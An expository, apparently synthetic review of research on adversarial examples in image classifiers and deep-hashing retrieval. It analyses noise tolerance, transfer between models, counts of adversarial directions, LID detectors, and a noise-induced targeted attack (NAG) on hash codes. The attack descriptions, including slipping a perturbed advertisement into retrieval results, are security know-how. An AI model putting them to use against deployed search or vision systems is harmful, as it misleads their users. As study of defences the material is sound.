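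### What a noise test misses

Testing with noise that is equally strong in every direction cannot show how many independent adversarial directions there are. On average, only 3.2% of the noise's squared length lies in a 25-dimensional subspace of MNIST's 784 dimensions. With 150,528 dimensions, the share is 0.017%. Even slight noise therefore moves the example out of the subspace, and whether the example stays adversarial depends almost entirely on the other directions.

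Noise tolerance also depends on depth and the number of nearby boundaries. The table gives the share of noisy copies that leave each of three simple regions of equal depth. In the third region, 30 flat boundaries meet at right angles.

| $D/s$ | One flat boundary | Slab with the example in the middle | 30 perpendicular boundaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 31.7% | 99.4% |
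| 0.5 | 30.9% | 61.7% | almost 100% |

These figures follow from the formula for one boundary, and a real network need not match them. They show that an example can have low noise tolerance because it is shallow or because many boundaries surround it. Strong noise helps to distinguish the half-space from the slab, because the share that leaves approaches 50% for the half-space and 100% for the slab.

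Paiton and colleagues found several wrong classes near a single image, so noise can move an adversarial example out of one wrong class's region and into another's. A count of noisy copies that keep the original wrong label excludes such a copy, but it is still adversarial under an untargeted criterion.

The direction of the noise can matter more than its strength. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the theory to Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how strong the noise is in each direction. For a linear model with weights $w$, the noise needed to change the label scales as

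$$\|r^*\|_2\,\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|\sqrt\Sigma\,w\|_2}.$$

They showed that this also holds approximately for a curved boundary that fits between two nearby parallel planes. Only the component of the noise along the normal affects the label. If that component is zero, the denominator is zero and noise of any strength leaves the label unchanged.

The shortest adversarial perturbation that crosses a flat boundary runs along the boundary's normal, so noise perpendicular to the perturbation can never cross back. A test that removes the perturbation's direction from its noise therefore reduces the return probability from $\Phi(-D/s)$ to zero, however small the depth $D$, even though the noise looks the same.

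Other attacks do not follow the normal exactly. If the perturbation makes an angle $\theta$ with the normal, noise perpendicular to the perturbation still has a standard deviation of up to $s\sin\theta$ along the normal. For FGSM on a linear model with Gaussian weights, $\theta$ is about 37 degrees, so the noise keeps about 60% of its strength along the normal. The same perpendicular-noise test can therefore give different tolerances for two attacks at the same depth.

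Franceschi and colleagues tested their predictions on VGG-19, an ImageNet network, by adding noise only to nearly white pixels. Across 30,000 images, the noise needed was mostly between $\sqrt d/2$ and $2\sqrt d$ times the distance to the boundary, as predicted. Some images with many white pixels needed more. The researchers suspected that white pixels, which are common in backgrounds, are related to the network's boundaries in a way that a random direction would not be.

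### A second model with a shifted boundary

Depth can also explain transfer. Suppose the clean image is at distance $a$ from the source model's flat boundary, and the target model has a parallel boundary at distance $a+S$. A perturbation of length $R$ along the normal puts the adversarial example at depth $D=R-a$ past the source's boundary and $D-S$ past the target's, so it transfers when $D>S$.

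The shift $S$ will vary between images and target models. At any given depth $D$, the transfer rate is the share of cases in which $S$ is smaller than $D$, so deeper examples transfer at least as often. They also tolerate more noise on the source, so noise-tolerant examples should transfer better even though both adversarial regions are half-spaces and neither is larger than the other. Tramèr and colleagues had explained transfer by perturbations that "overshoot" the source's boundary. The link from overshoot to noise tolerance is an inference from the flat-boundary formula.

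A noise test can still be too weak to pick out the examples that transfer. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.32 between two networks' boundaries in the adversarial direction, compared with 1.64 from the clean image to the source's boundary. If the same proportions held for an OverFeat image, an example just deep enough to transfer would need noise about 27 times as long as its distortion before 1% of its noisy copies returned to the original class. The strongest noise in the 2015 probes was 5.7 times as long as the distortion. Under these assumptions, examples that overshoot the source's boundary by 2% and by 15% would both survive noise equal in length to their distortion, and neither would transfer.

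The assumption of parallel boundaries has some support. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues plotted the boundaries of several ImageNet models on a plane through one image, with one model's gradient and a random direction as axes. The boundaries aligned very well, and the researchers considered this a partial explanation for untargeted transfer. But boundaries that align on one plane can still tilt away from each other in other dimensions.

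The prediction is weaker when the target's boundary is tilted relative to the source's. If the angle between their normals is $\varphi$ and the target's boundary is at distance $b$ from the clean image, the example's depth on the target is $R\cos\varphi-b$. Each extra unit of depth on the source therefore adds only half a unit on the target at 60 degrees, and nothing at 90 degrees. Noise tolerance on the source is the same in all these cases because it doesn't depend on the target's boundary.

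The effect of depth also remains when every example has the same budget. With $R$ fixed, $D=R-a$ is largest for clean images close to the source's boundary. If these images are also close to the target's boundary, their adversarial examples will be noise-tolerant and likely to transfer simply because the images were easy to attack.

A test of whether the region's size matters must therefore compare examples that have the same depth on the source model and come from clean images at similar distances from that model's decision boundary. If the more noise-tolerant examples still transferred more often, depth alone could not explain transfer.

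## Counting the adversarial directions two models share

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues counted the separate directions that make a model err, which noise tests can't do. They used perpendicular perturbations and tried them on two models. If the perturbations didn't have to be perpendicular, an attacker could inflate the count with endless slight variations of a single one.

Their most successful technique was the gradient aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS). It relies on a short lemma about how many perpendicular vectors can all point partly along the same gradient.

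### How many directions can follow one gradient

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at a clean image with $d$ input values. Suppose that $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length at most 1, and that each satisfies $g^\top r_i\ge a\|g\|_2$ for some number $a$ between 0 and 1. According to the lemma, the largest possible number of such vectors is

$$k=\min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{a^2}\right\rfloor,\,d\right).$$

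To prove that $k$ can't be larger, stretch each vector to length 1 and call the result $\hat r_i$. Stretching can only increase the inner product with $g$. By Pythagoras, the squared projections of $g$ onto perpendicular unit vectors add up to no more than its own squared length, so

$$\|g\|_2^2\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^k (g^\top \hat r_i)^2\;\ge\; k\,a^2\|g\|_2^2.$$

Dividing by $a^2\|g\|_2^2$ gives $k\le 1/a^2$, and no more than $d$ perpendicular vectors fit into $d$ dimensions.

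To prove that $k$ can be this large, take $k$ perpendicular unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_k$ and let $z=(e_1+\dots+e_k)/\sqrt k$. This vector has length 1, and its inner product with each $e_i$ is $1/\sqrt k$. Rotate the set so that $z$ points along $g$. Each rotated $e_i$ then has an inner product of $\|g\|_2/\sqrt k$ with $g$, which is at least $a\|g\|_2$ because $k\le1/a^2$.

An attack needs perturbations of length at most $\epsilon$ that each raise the loss by at least some amount $\gamma$, enough to change the label. To a first approximation, a perturbation $r$ raises the loss by $g^\top r$. Writing $r=\epsilon u$, where $u$ has length at most 1, turns the requirement into $g^\top u\ge\gamma/\epsilon$. This matches the lemma if

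$$a=\frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\approx\left(\frac{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

With a budget of 5, a gradient of length 2 and a required loss increase of 1.5, $a$ is 0.15 and the lemma allows 44 directions. Doubling either the budget or the gradient's length halves $a$ and raises the number of directions to 177.

The paper prints this ratio upside down, as $\epsilon\|g\|_2/\gamma$. That must be a slip, because an attack can only work if $\epsilon\|g\|_2$ is at least $\gamma$, which makes the printed ratio 1 or more. The number of directions shrinks with the square of the required loss increase and grows with the square of the budget. The paper's informal summary reverses both relationships. It is right that a smoother loss allows fewer directions, if "smooth" means having a small gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues,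 2017) gives the bound correctly.

The slip doesn't necessarily affect the counts, because Tramèr and colleagues tried several values of $\gamma$ for each image, ran the network on the resulting perturbations and kept the set that caused the most misclassifications.

If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance $D$ from the clean image, a perturbation must move at least $D$ along the normal, so the lemma applies with $a=D/\epsilon$ and gives about $(\epsilon/D)^2$ directions. A linear classifier with two classes has only one direction that matters, yet a budget of five times the distance to its boundary allows 25 mutually perpendicular adversarial perturbations. All 25 work because each has a component along the normal equal to a fifth of its length. A high GAAS count therefore isn't evidence of many separate weaknesses, because a large budget is enough to produce a high count.

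### The counts on digits and malware

The first pair of models were fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits, and the source had fewer layers than the target. The second pair were convolutional networks. Tramèr and colleagues limited perturbations to a Euclidean length of 5. They counted transfer only when both models classified the clean image correctly and the perturbed image fooled the source.

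They also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space that the GAAS directions span, and recorded how often these fooled each model.

| MNIST networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random points that fool the source | Random points that fool the target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

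The counts are averages per image, and the most vulnerable images had over 200 adversarial directions on the fully connected source model. The often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions comes only from the fully connected pair. The convolutional pair, which is closer to the image classifiers people used in 2017, shared about two.

The count also depends heavily on the search method. Another technique searched for perturbations only in the region around each image where the network is exactly linear. On the fully connected pair, it found an average of 2.58 directions per image, of which 0.45 transferred. For 70% of images, none transferred. A technique using second derivatives of the loss found only one direction, which was close to the gradient.

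For malware detection, Tramèr and colleagues used DREBIN, a dataset of Android apps, and reduced it to 1,000 yes-or-no features per app. They divided the most influential features into separate groups of up to 10 and flipped one group at a time. Because the groups share no features, the resulting perturbations are perpendicular. At least one group worked for 89% of the apps. On average, 42 groups fooled the source network, and 22 of those also fooled the target. Flipping 10 random features caused no extra errors. The researchers did not check that every altered app still worked as intended, so some of these perturbations may not be usable attacks.

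The overlap between the two models' adversarial subspaces in these experiments must come from something the models have in common, such as gradients that point in similar directions. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adversarial subspaces with more dimensions are more likely to intersect, but dimension alone can't produce this overlap. Two randomly placed 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space almost certainly meet only at the origin, because 44 plus 44 is less than 784.

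*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) uses the alignment of several models' gradients as a measure of the adversarial subspace they share. Training the models to have misaligned gradients made the ensemble more robust to transfer attacks.

### Why random points transfer better than the directions themselves

On the convolutional networks, only about one direction in seven transferred, but 63% of random points in the span fooled the target. The lemma's construction shows how both can happen. Each of its $k$ directions has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt k$ with the gradient. When the directions are added in equal amounts, their components perpendicular to the gradient cancel, leaving a vector exactly along the gradient.

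With 15 directions and perturbations of length 5, a perturbation along any one direction moves an image only 1.3 along the gradient. A mixture of all 15 with random positive weights, rescaled to the same length, moves it about 4 if the weights follow the positive half of a Gaussian. If the target's boundary is flat, perpendicular to the same gradient and 2 away from the image, nearly every mixture crosses it, though no single-direction perturbation does.

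The transfer rates of a plain gradient step support this explanation. The step transferred about 68% of the time between the convolutional networks and 94% between the fully connected ones. Random points in the span fooled the targets slightly less often, at 63% and 89%, as expected for perturbations that roughly follow the gradient.

The paper describes the samples only as random perturbations in the spanned space and does not give the signs of the weights. If the weights are as likely to be negative as positive, about half of the mixtures point away from the gradient and, to a first approximation, lower the loss. A nearly linear source could not then reach a fooling rate of 99%. So either the weights were mostly positive, or the network was far from linear at a length of 5. If the weights were mostly positive, the result covers only a cone around the gradient, and most of the span was never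 tested.

Sharing one direction, the gradient, would therefore be enough to produce high fooling rates for random points, so these rates don't show that the two models share all the dimensions of the span.

### How far apart the boundaries lie

Tramèr and colleagues also directly compared the positions of two models' decision boundaries. They started from a clean image, moved along a straight line in steps of 0.05 and recorded the distance at which each model's label changed. If these distances are $m_1$ and $m_2$, the gap between the boundaries along that line is $|m_1-m_2|$.

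The researchers used three kinds of line from an image: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input that the model put in another class. They compared two classical classifiers, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, and a neural network. For most pairs and directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first model's boundary. But the gaps were much larger for adversarial examples made on the support vector machine, which the researchers attributed to how their implementation handled ten classes.

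When the target was adversarially trained, the average gap between the two neural networks' decision boundaries in the adversarial direction grew from 0.32 to 0.63. The source's boundary was 1.64 from the input on average, so a perturbation would need a length of about 2.27 to cross both, well below the 5 the attack used. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had hardly moved the boundaries.

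That conclusion no longer holds for stronger defences. Paiton and colleagues tested two networks that had been trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, perturbing each image by a length of 0.5 along the nearest adversarial direction they could find. The ordinary network classified none of the images correctly, but the adversarially trained one got 65.4% right. Djilani and colleagues also measured very low transfer rates against defended models. Even undefended models do not always have boundaries close together, since Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between two vulnerable models.

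The distances allow a rough check on the direction counts. If the source's boundary were flat and 1.64 away, a budget of 5 would allow nine perpendicular directions. If the target had a parallel boundary 0.32 further on, six of the nine would transfer. That share, about two thirds, is not far from the measured 56% for the fully connected networks, but the counts of nine and six are much lower than the measured 44 and 25.

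Curved boundaries could explain the difference, but so could variation in how far images lie from the boundary. For example, two images at distances of 0.5 and 2.78 have an average distance of 1.64. The first allows 100 directions and the second three, so the average count is over 50. The comparison is loose because the distances and counts come from slightly different networks, but it shows that flat boundaries at different distances could produce counts as high as those Tramèr and colleagues reported.

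The budget of 5 is large for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that length can turn 25 pixels from black to white. It also exceeds the average distance, about 4, that an image must move toward a real digit of another class before the logistic regression's prediction changes. The count of 25 dimensions depends heavily on this budget. Under a flat-boundary model, halving the budget to 2.5 would cut the number of directions to about a quarter.

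### Recounts on larger networks

GAAS originally worked only for Euclidean budgets. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues extended it to the max norm using regular Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of $+1$ and $-1$ whose rows are perpendicular and each add up to $\sqrt k$. They repeated each row across the image and multiplied it by the signs of the gradient. For $k=4$, this gives four perpendicular perturbations that each match the gradient's sign on 75% of the input values, and for $k=100$, it gives 100 that each match on only 55%.

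They tried this in 2017 on 500 ImageNet photographs, with budgets of 4, 10 and 16 colour steps and at most 100 directions per photograph. Inception v3, a large convolutional network, had more than 50 adversarial directions for 30% of the photographs. For an adversarially trained version, at budgets of 10 or more, the search found no direction for about 80% of the photographs and at least 90 directions for most of the rest. The researchers thought the search found none for so many photographs because training had made the gradient misleading, not because the photographs were safe. This seriously limits any count that starts from the gradient. The experiment also counted directions on one model at a time, so it doesn't show how many directions two ImageNet models share.

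Paiton and colleagues found a separate problem with the MNIST counts. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and Tramèr and colleagues enforced this by clipping each value after adding the perturbation. Clipping changes a perturbation's direction, so perpendicular perturbations may not stay perpendicular. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no two clipped perturbations were exactly perpendicular.

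Clipping could have a large effect on MNIST, because more than 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1. It cancels any change that would push a pixel below 0 or above 1. If increases and decreases are equally likely, clipping cancels about 40% of all pixel changes. The clipped perturbations may still span as many dimensions as before, but the lemma's upper limit no longer applies to them.

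To avoid both problems, Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation that fools the network, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on, with the pixel limits built into the search. On CIFAR-10, they stopped looking after 50 directions per image, and they found that many for all 100 test images. On MNIST, they found fewer than 30 for more than 95% of the images.

This search is stricter than GAAS. On a linear model with ten classes and no pixel limits, it could find at most nine directions, because only nine independent normals exist and the search uses up the nearest boundary's normal first. Finding 50 therefore suggests that the boundaries bend towards the image in many directions, or at least that the network is far from linear. The distances also grew slowly. With a perturbation of length 0.25, the ordinary network classified 1.9% of images correctly along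 the first direction and 10.5% along the tenth.

MNIST seems to be an unrepresentative dataset for counting adversarial directions. Even at a length of 4, a perturbation along the tenth direction failed to change the classification of about a third of its images. Paiton and colleagues found that most MNIST adversarial examples occupy thin regions between the decision boundary and the edge of the valid pixel range. The best-known count of shared directions therefore comes from a dataset where the limits on pixel values leave unusually little room for them. Paiton and colleagues counted many more directions on CIFAR-10, but they did not test transfer, so their count does not show how many of those directions a second model shares.

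*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) derives a set of directions at each input from the network's trained parameters. Removing these directions from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. Most of the attack's success therefore depended on a limited set of directions, at least for the small perturbations in that test.

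*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) considers all the images, anywhere in input space, that a network confidently assigns to a class. For ResNets, CLIP models and ImageNet networks, this set has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the set of natural images that people recognise as members of the class. This is evidence that adversarial regions are large in models much bigger than those of 2017, but not that different models share these regions.

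### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Another approach infers dimension from the distances between an example and its neighbours. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, started from the fact that the volume of an $m$-dimensional ball grows as the $m$th power of its radius. Suppose $F(r)$ is the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of the example. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is then

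$$\mathrm{LID}=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

If $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, this equals $m$. In practice one has only a sample of data points, so Ma and colleagues estimated LID from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, where $r_k$ is the largest:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

The estimate is high when the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. About half of the neighbours lie beyond 50% of the largest distance in one dimension and beyond 93% in ten dimensions, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface.

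Ma and colleagues calculated LID at every layer of a network, using the layer's activations in place of pixel values. They took the $k$ nearest neighbours from random batches of 100 ordinary images, with $k$ set to 20 or 30. They then trained a simple classifier on the LID values to separate adversarial images from clean images and from images with random noise of the same size.

They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random adversarial image higher than a random ordinary one. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for very small perturbations, their detector's AUC was 99.24% on MNIST, 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 97.60% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. A detector that combined two earlier measures reached 95.35%, 93.77% and 90.66%. Their detector did worse against a single-gradient-step attack on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 82.38%.

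Higher LID need not mean that the adversarial region has more dimensions. The estimate uses neighbours that are ordinary images, so it describes how ordinary data lie around the example and never samples the region that the model misclassifies. Moving a point off the data is enough to raise the estimate. For instance, a point may lie directly above a flat sheet of evenly spread data, with its neighbours filling a disc whose radius equals the point's height. The neighbours are then between 1 and 1.41 times that height away, and the formula gives about 6.5, although the sheet has two dimensions and no model is involved.

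The layers where the difference appeared support this reading. On CIFAR-10, LID separated adversarial from ordinary images only in the last, fully connected layers, most clearly in the output layer. In the input space, where attackers perturb images and where models would have to share a region, LID hardly distinguished the two kinds of image.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varied the attack's confidence, which is how far the wrong class's score must exceed all others. Ma and colleagues had used a confidence of zero, which yields examples that have barely crossed the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89.17% of the Carlini and Wagner examples at that setting but only 43.18% at a confidence of 20, even though Lu and colleagues had trained it on examples at that confidence. When they trained it on five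 confidence levels together, it did worse, catching less than 45% of the examples at every level.

Ma and colleagues tried an attack that also minimised LID, and it failed at least 95.7% of the time. But Lu and colleagues cite work from the same year by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in which high-confidence adversarial examples got past the LID detector.

The transfer tests by Lu and colleagues bear most directly on shared regions. They made adversarial examples on one network and gave them to another that had an LID detector. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught as few as 1.01% of them, but this is a weak objection because the second network classified 96.30% of those images correctly anyway. MNIST gives better evidence:

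| Confidence of the Carlini and Wagner attack | Examples the second MNIST network classified correctly | Examples the LID detector caught |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 98.89% | 25.90% |
| 20 | 57.96% | 34.67% |
| 40 | 5.24% | 36.29% |

Raising the confidence took examples from almost never transferring to almost always transferring, but barely changed the detection rate. LID was therefore a poor guide to which examples transfer, and confidence was a much better one. Confidence is closely related to depth, since a larger lead for the wrong class usually means the example lies further past the source's boundary. But the perturbations could also grow with the confidence, so these figures can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of perturbation size.

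## Estimating the region with noise in image-retrieval networks

Tabacof and Valle (2015) had only suggested that dense adversarial regions help examples transfer. In *You See What I Want You To See*, Xiao and Wang (2021) compared how well adversarial examples tolerate random noise with how well they transfer. They studied image retrieval, in which a search engine finds database images similar to one a user submits. They concluded that noise tolerance on the source model can predict transfer, and they built an attack on that idea.

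### Targeted attacks on hash codes

A search engine that uses deep hashing gives every image a short binary code and compares the codes instead of the pictures. A network computes $K$ numbers for an image $x$, and the code $h(x)$ keeps only their signs, as a row of $+1$s and $-1$s. Training pushes similar images towards similar codes. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions in which they differ:

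$$D_h(x_i,x_j)=\tfrac12\big(K-h(x_i)\,h(x_j)^\top\big).$$

Two 64-bit codes that differ in five positions have an inner product of 59 − 5 = 54, and the formula gives a distance of 5. Xiao and Wang set the retrieval threshold $T_h$ to 5, so a search returned every stored image within that distance of the query.

An attacker might want an advertisement for beer to appear whenever someone searches for lotion. The attacker perturbs the advertisement until its code is within a Hamming distance of 5 from the code of some lotion photograph, then gets it into the database. Hamming distance is symmetric, so a search with that photograph returns the advertisement. To measure transfer, Xiao and Wang submitted the adversarial image to the target network and counted the attack as successful if the image retrieved at least 10 images of the target class.

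The target region is very small. With 64-bit codes, a common length, only about one in 2.2 trillion possible codes lies within 5 bits of a given code. Most of the others have no stored image nearby, so an attack that goes slightly wrong usually retrieves nothing. In their supplementary material, Xiao and Wang tried an attack that repeatedly queries the target model instead of using a source model. It diverted searches away from the original class at least 98% of the time, but steered them to a chosen class at most 0.7% of the time. They explained that once the search for a perturbation enters an empty part of the code space, the network returns no images, so the attacker can't tell how to adjust the perturbation.

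Targeted attacks transfer poorly between classifiers. In 2016, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reported that a second model rarely gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen, even with larger perturbations. When Xiao and Wang made targeted examples on ResNet152 and tested them on ResNet50, about 10% transferred in classification and under 1% in retrieval.

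### The volume conjecture

Xiao and Wang pictured the adversarial region as an $n$-dimensional sphere whose radius is the shortest distance from the centre to a boundary. They conjectured that transfer is proportional to the volume of the sphere an attack produces, because an example transfers when the source and target share part of that sphere.

The conjecture can't be literally true. In an input space of 150,528 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about $10^{650}$, but a transfer rate can't exceed 100%. One can test only the weaker claim that attacks with a larger radius transfer more often.

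The radius they defined is also hard to measure, because random noise rarely moves a point along the shortest path out of a region. They justified using noise by citing the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, but at an adversarial example that theorem relates noise to the example's depth in the region, not to the volume on the adversarial side.

### The search for a noise level

Xiao and Wang extended Yu and colleagues' noise-based detector into a bisection search that estimates the radius. The search takes a set of adversarial examples made with one attack, a maximum noise level $R$, and the share $\beta$ of those examples that must survive the noise.

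1. Set $m$ to the midpoint of the current range, which starts as 0 to $R$.
2. For each adversarial example $x'=x+\epsilon$, draw Gaussian noise $r$ and remove its component along the perturbation $\epsilon$:
$$r\leftarrow r-\Big(r\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\|\epsilon\|_2}\Big)\frac{\epsilon}{\|\epsilon\|_2}.$$
3. Rescale the noise so that its largest absolute value is $m$:
$$r\leftarrow m\,\frac{r}{\|r\|_\infty}.$$
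4. Run the source model on $x'+r$ and count the examples whose codes are still within 5 of the target image's code.
5. If the surviving share is below $\beta$, continue in the lower half of the range. Otherwise continue in the upper half.

The search ends with a value of $m$, a radius for a whole set of examples, although Xiao and Wang described it as corresponding to the volume of the adversarial space. It is measured as the largest change that the noise makes to any single colour value.

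Noise measured in this unit is weaker than it sounds. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the largest of that many independent Gaussian values is typically about 4.6 standard deviations from zero. Noise at level $m$ therefore has a per-pixel standard deviation of only about $m/4.6$, which is about 7 colour steps at level 32 and 14 at level 64. A perturbation that changes every value by its full budget of 16 has more than twice the Euclidean length of noise at level 32. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the largest value is closer to 3.7 standard deviations from zero, so the same level means stronger noise. The standard deviation of the initial draw, set to 1/3, has no effect because the rescaling cancels it.

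Noise with its component along the perturbation removed may never bring an example back across a single flat boundary, which could have ruined the test. Retrieval largely avoids this problem because each bit of the code has its own boundary, the surface where that bit changes sign. Suppose that 64 such boundaries have mutually perpendicular normals and that the perturbation is made up of equal components along these normals. Its cosine with each normal is then 1/8, and noise perpendicular to the perturbation keeps more than 99% of its strength along every normal, so the test still depends on how far the example lies past the boundaries.

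### How much noise the examples survived

Xiao and Wang compared three attacks. The first was PGD, aimed at a target image. The second added input diversity (DI), which applies a random geometric transformation to the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact position. The third, DI-Mom, also added momentum, which makes each step follow a running average of past gradients. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that still retrieved the target on the source model after noise was added.

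| Budget and attack | No noise | Level 4 | Level 8 | Level 16 | Level 32 | Level 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16, PGD | 96.7 | 96.1 | 93.2 | 69.5 | 24.0 | 4.5 |
| 16, DI | 95.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 76.6 | 29.0 | 6.0 |
| 16, DI-Mom | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 96.5 | 38.6 |
| 32, PGD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 79.4 | 12.4 |
| 32, DI | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 82.3 | 15.7 |
| 32, DI-Mom | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 70.2 |

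Input diversity alone made little difference to how many examples survived the noise, but adding momentum greatly increased the number. At a budget of 16 and a noise level of 32, 24.0% of the PGD examples survived, compared with 29.0% for DI and 96.5% for DI-Mom.

The survival rate of PGD examples fell to 4.5%. A single flat boundary would leave half of them, so boundaries must lie on many sides of most examples, as the structure of the codes would suggest. An example whose code matches the target exactly leaves the region when noise flips any six bits. If each of 64 bits flips independently with a probability of 5%, the example stays in the region 90% of the time. This falls to 37% when the flip probability is 10%, and to 7% when it is 15%.

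Real bits don't flip independently, but the calculation suggests that a single example should go from usually surviving to rarely surviving over a narrow range of noise. If every bit is equally far from its own boundary, survival drops from 90% to 7% when the noise rises by only about 60%. In the measurements, PGD's survival at a budget of 16 fell from 93.2% to 4.5% over an eightfold rise in noise. Examples made with the same attack and budget therefore probably differ a great deal in noise tolerance, and a test across individual examples needs that variation.

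Doubling the budget from 16 to 32 doubled the noise level that half of PGD's examples survive, from about 23 to about 46 by linear interpolation. A larger budget doesn't change the network, so it can't enlarge the set of inputs that the network maps close to the target. It can only put the example deeper in the same region or in another one.

The same applies to the three attacks, which all targeted the same kind of network. Xiao and Wang's "sphere generated by an attack" is better understood as describing where that attack's examples end up.

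Some evidence suggests that targeted attacks on hashing networks place their examples deep inside the adversarial region. In *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023) examined the $K$ numbers a network computes before it keeps only their signs. For targeted adversarial images, these numbers were almost exactly $+1$ or $-1$, closer than for clean images, so every bit was far from changing sign. They used this difference to detect attacks, but they measured it in the network's output, where distance need not match distance in the input.

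Momentum could produce greater depth simply by making the perturbation larger. In the main retrieval experiments, the attacks took 32 steps of size 1 with a budget of 32, so a colour value could move by the full budget only if nearly all its steps went the same way. Momentum makes the direction of the steps more consistent, which would increase the perturbation's Euclidean length even though the max-norm budget stays the same. If the attacks in the noise test behaved the same way, part of DI-Mom's noise tolerance may come from larger perturbations.

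### From three attacks to a prediction

Xiao and Wang noted that attacks that survived noise better generally also had higher transfer rates in the preliminary experiment. They concluded that random noise can be used to estimate the adversarial sphere and predict transfer.

That is very weak evidence for a prediction. Three attacks can come in only six orders, so two unrelated rankings would have a one in six chance of matching exactly. The attacks also differ in ways that could affect both quantities. Random transformations and momentum might improve transfer by removing details of the perturbation that only fool the source. Momentum also drives the examples deeper. The comparison doesn't control for depth or for the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

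The paper also does not correlate tolerance with transfer across individual examples. It gives one survival rate per attack at each budget and noise level, and one transfer rate per attack. Even a perfect correlation between these rates would not show whether the more tolerant examples *within* an attack are the ones that transfer.

The two measurements also define success differently. In the noise test, an example's code has to stay within 5 bits of the code of one chosen target image. In the transfer test, the example has to retrieve 10 images from the target's class, which may include images whose codes are some distance from the chosen image's code. An example can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

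### An attack that demands noise tolerance

An attack that seeks noise tolerance directly offers a stronger test than a comparison of existing attacks. If tolerance leads to transfer, raising it should raise the transfer rate too. Xiao and Wang designed such an attack, noise-induced adversarial generation (NAG). For a given noise strength $\sigma$ it solves

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty<\eta} D_h(x',x_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{r\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[D_h(x'+r,x_t)\big]\le T_h,$$

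where $x_t$ is the target image and $\eta$ is the budget. PGD would only bring the adversarial image's code as close as possible to the target's. NAG adds the condition that noisy copies of the image must, on average, also be within the retrieval threshold.

To solve the problem, they moved the condition into the objective with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal L(x',\lambda)=D_h(x',x_t)+\lambda\Big(\mathbb E_r\big[D_h(x'+r,x_t)\big]-T_h\Big).$$

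Each iteration takes a signed gradient step on the image to reduce $\mathcal L$ and projects the result back into the budget. It then changes $\lambda$ in proportion to how far the average distance exceeds the threshold. If noisy copies keep missing the target, $\lambda$ grows and the attack gives them more weight. Since the sign function has no useful gradient, the attack uses the function's continuous inputs instead. It estimates the average over noise from a few random draws, and 1, 4 and 8 draws all worked well.

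The attack runs once for each of several noise strengths. The attacker can't see the target model, and so can't pick the version that retrieves the most images from it. Instead, NAG runs the bisection search on each version and keeps the one with the largest radius on the source model. This choice relies on the volume conjecture.

Requiring an average distance below the threshold is fairly loose. If 64 bits flip independently and the average distance is exactly 5, about 38% of the noisy copies still miss the target. Xiao and Wang pointed out that the weighted penalty doesn't guarantee that NAG meets even this condition, which is partly why they added the final check with the bisection search. In the run they traced, the average distance started above the threshold and moved towards it during the attack.

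### Vulnerable and normal pairs

Some pairs of source and target images are much easier to attack than others. Xiao and Wang called a pair *vulnerable* if the codes of the two clean images are more than 5 but no more than 18 bits apart on the source model, and *normal* if they are farther apart. After an attack, images from vulnerable pairs were on average about 16 bits from the target on the second model, and images from normal pairs about 25. PGD barely reached the threshold on the second model after 30 steps on vulnerable pairs, and never came close on normal pairs.

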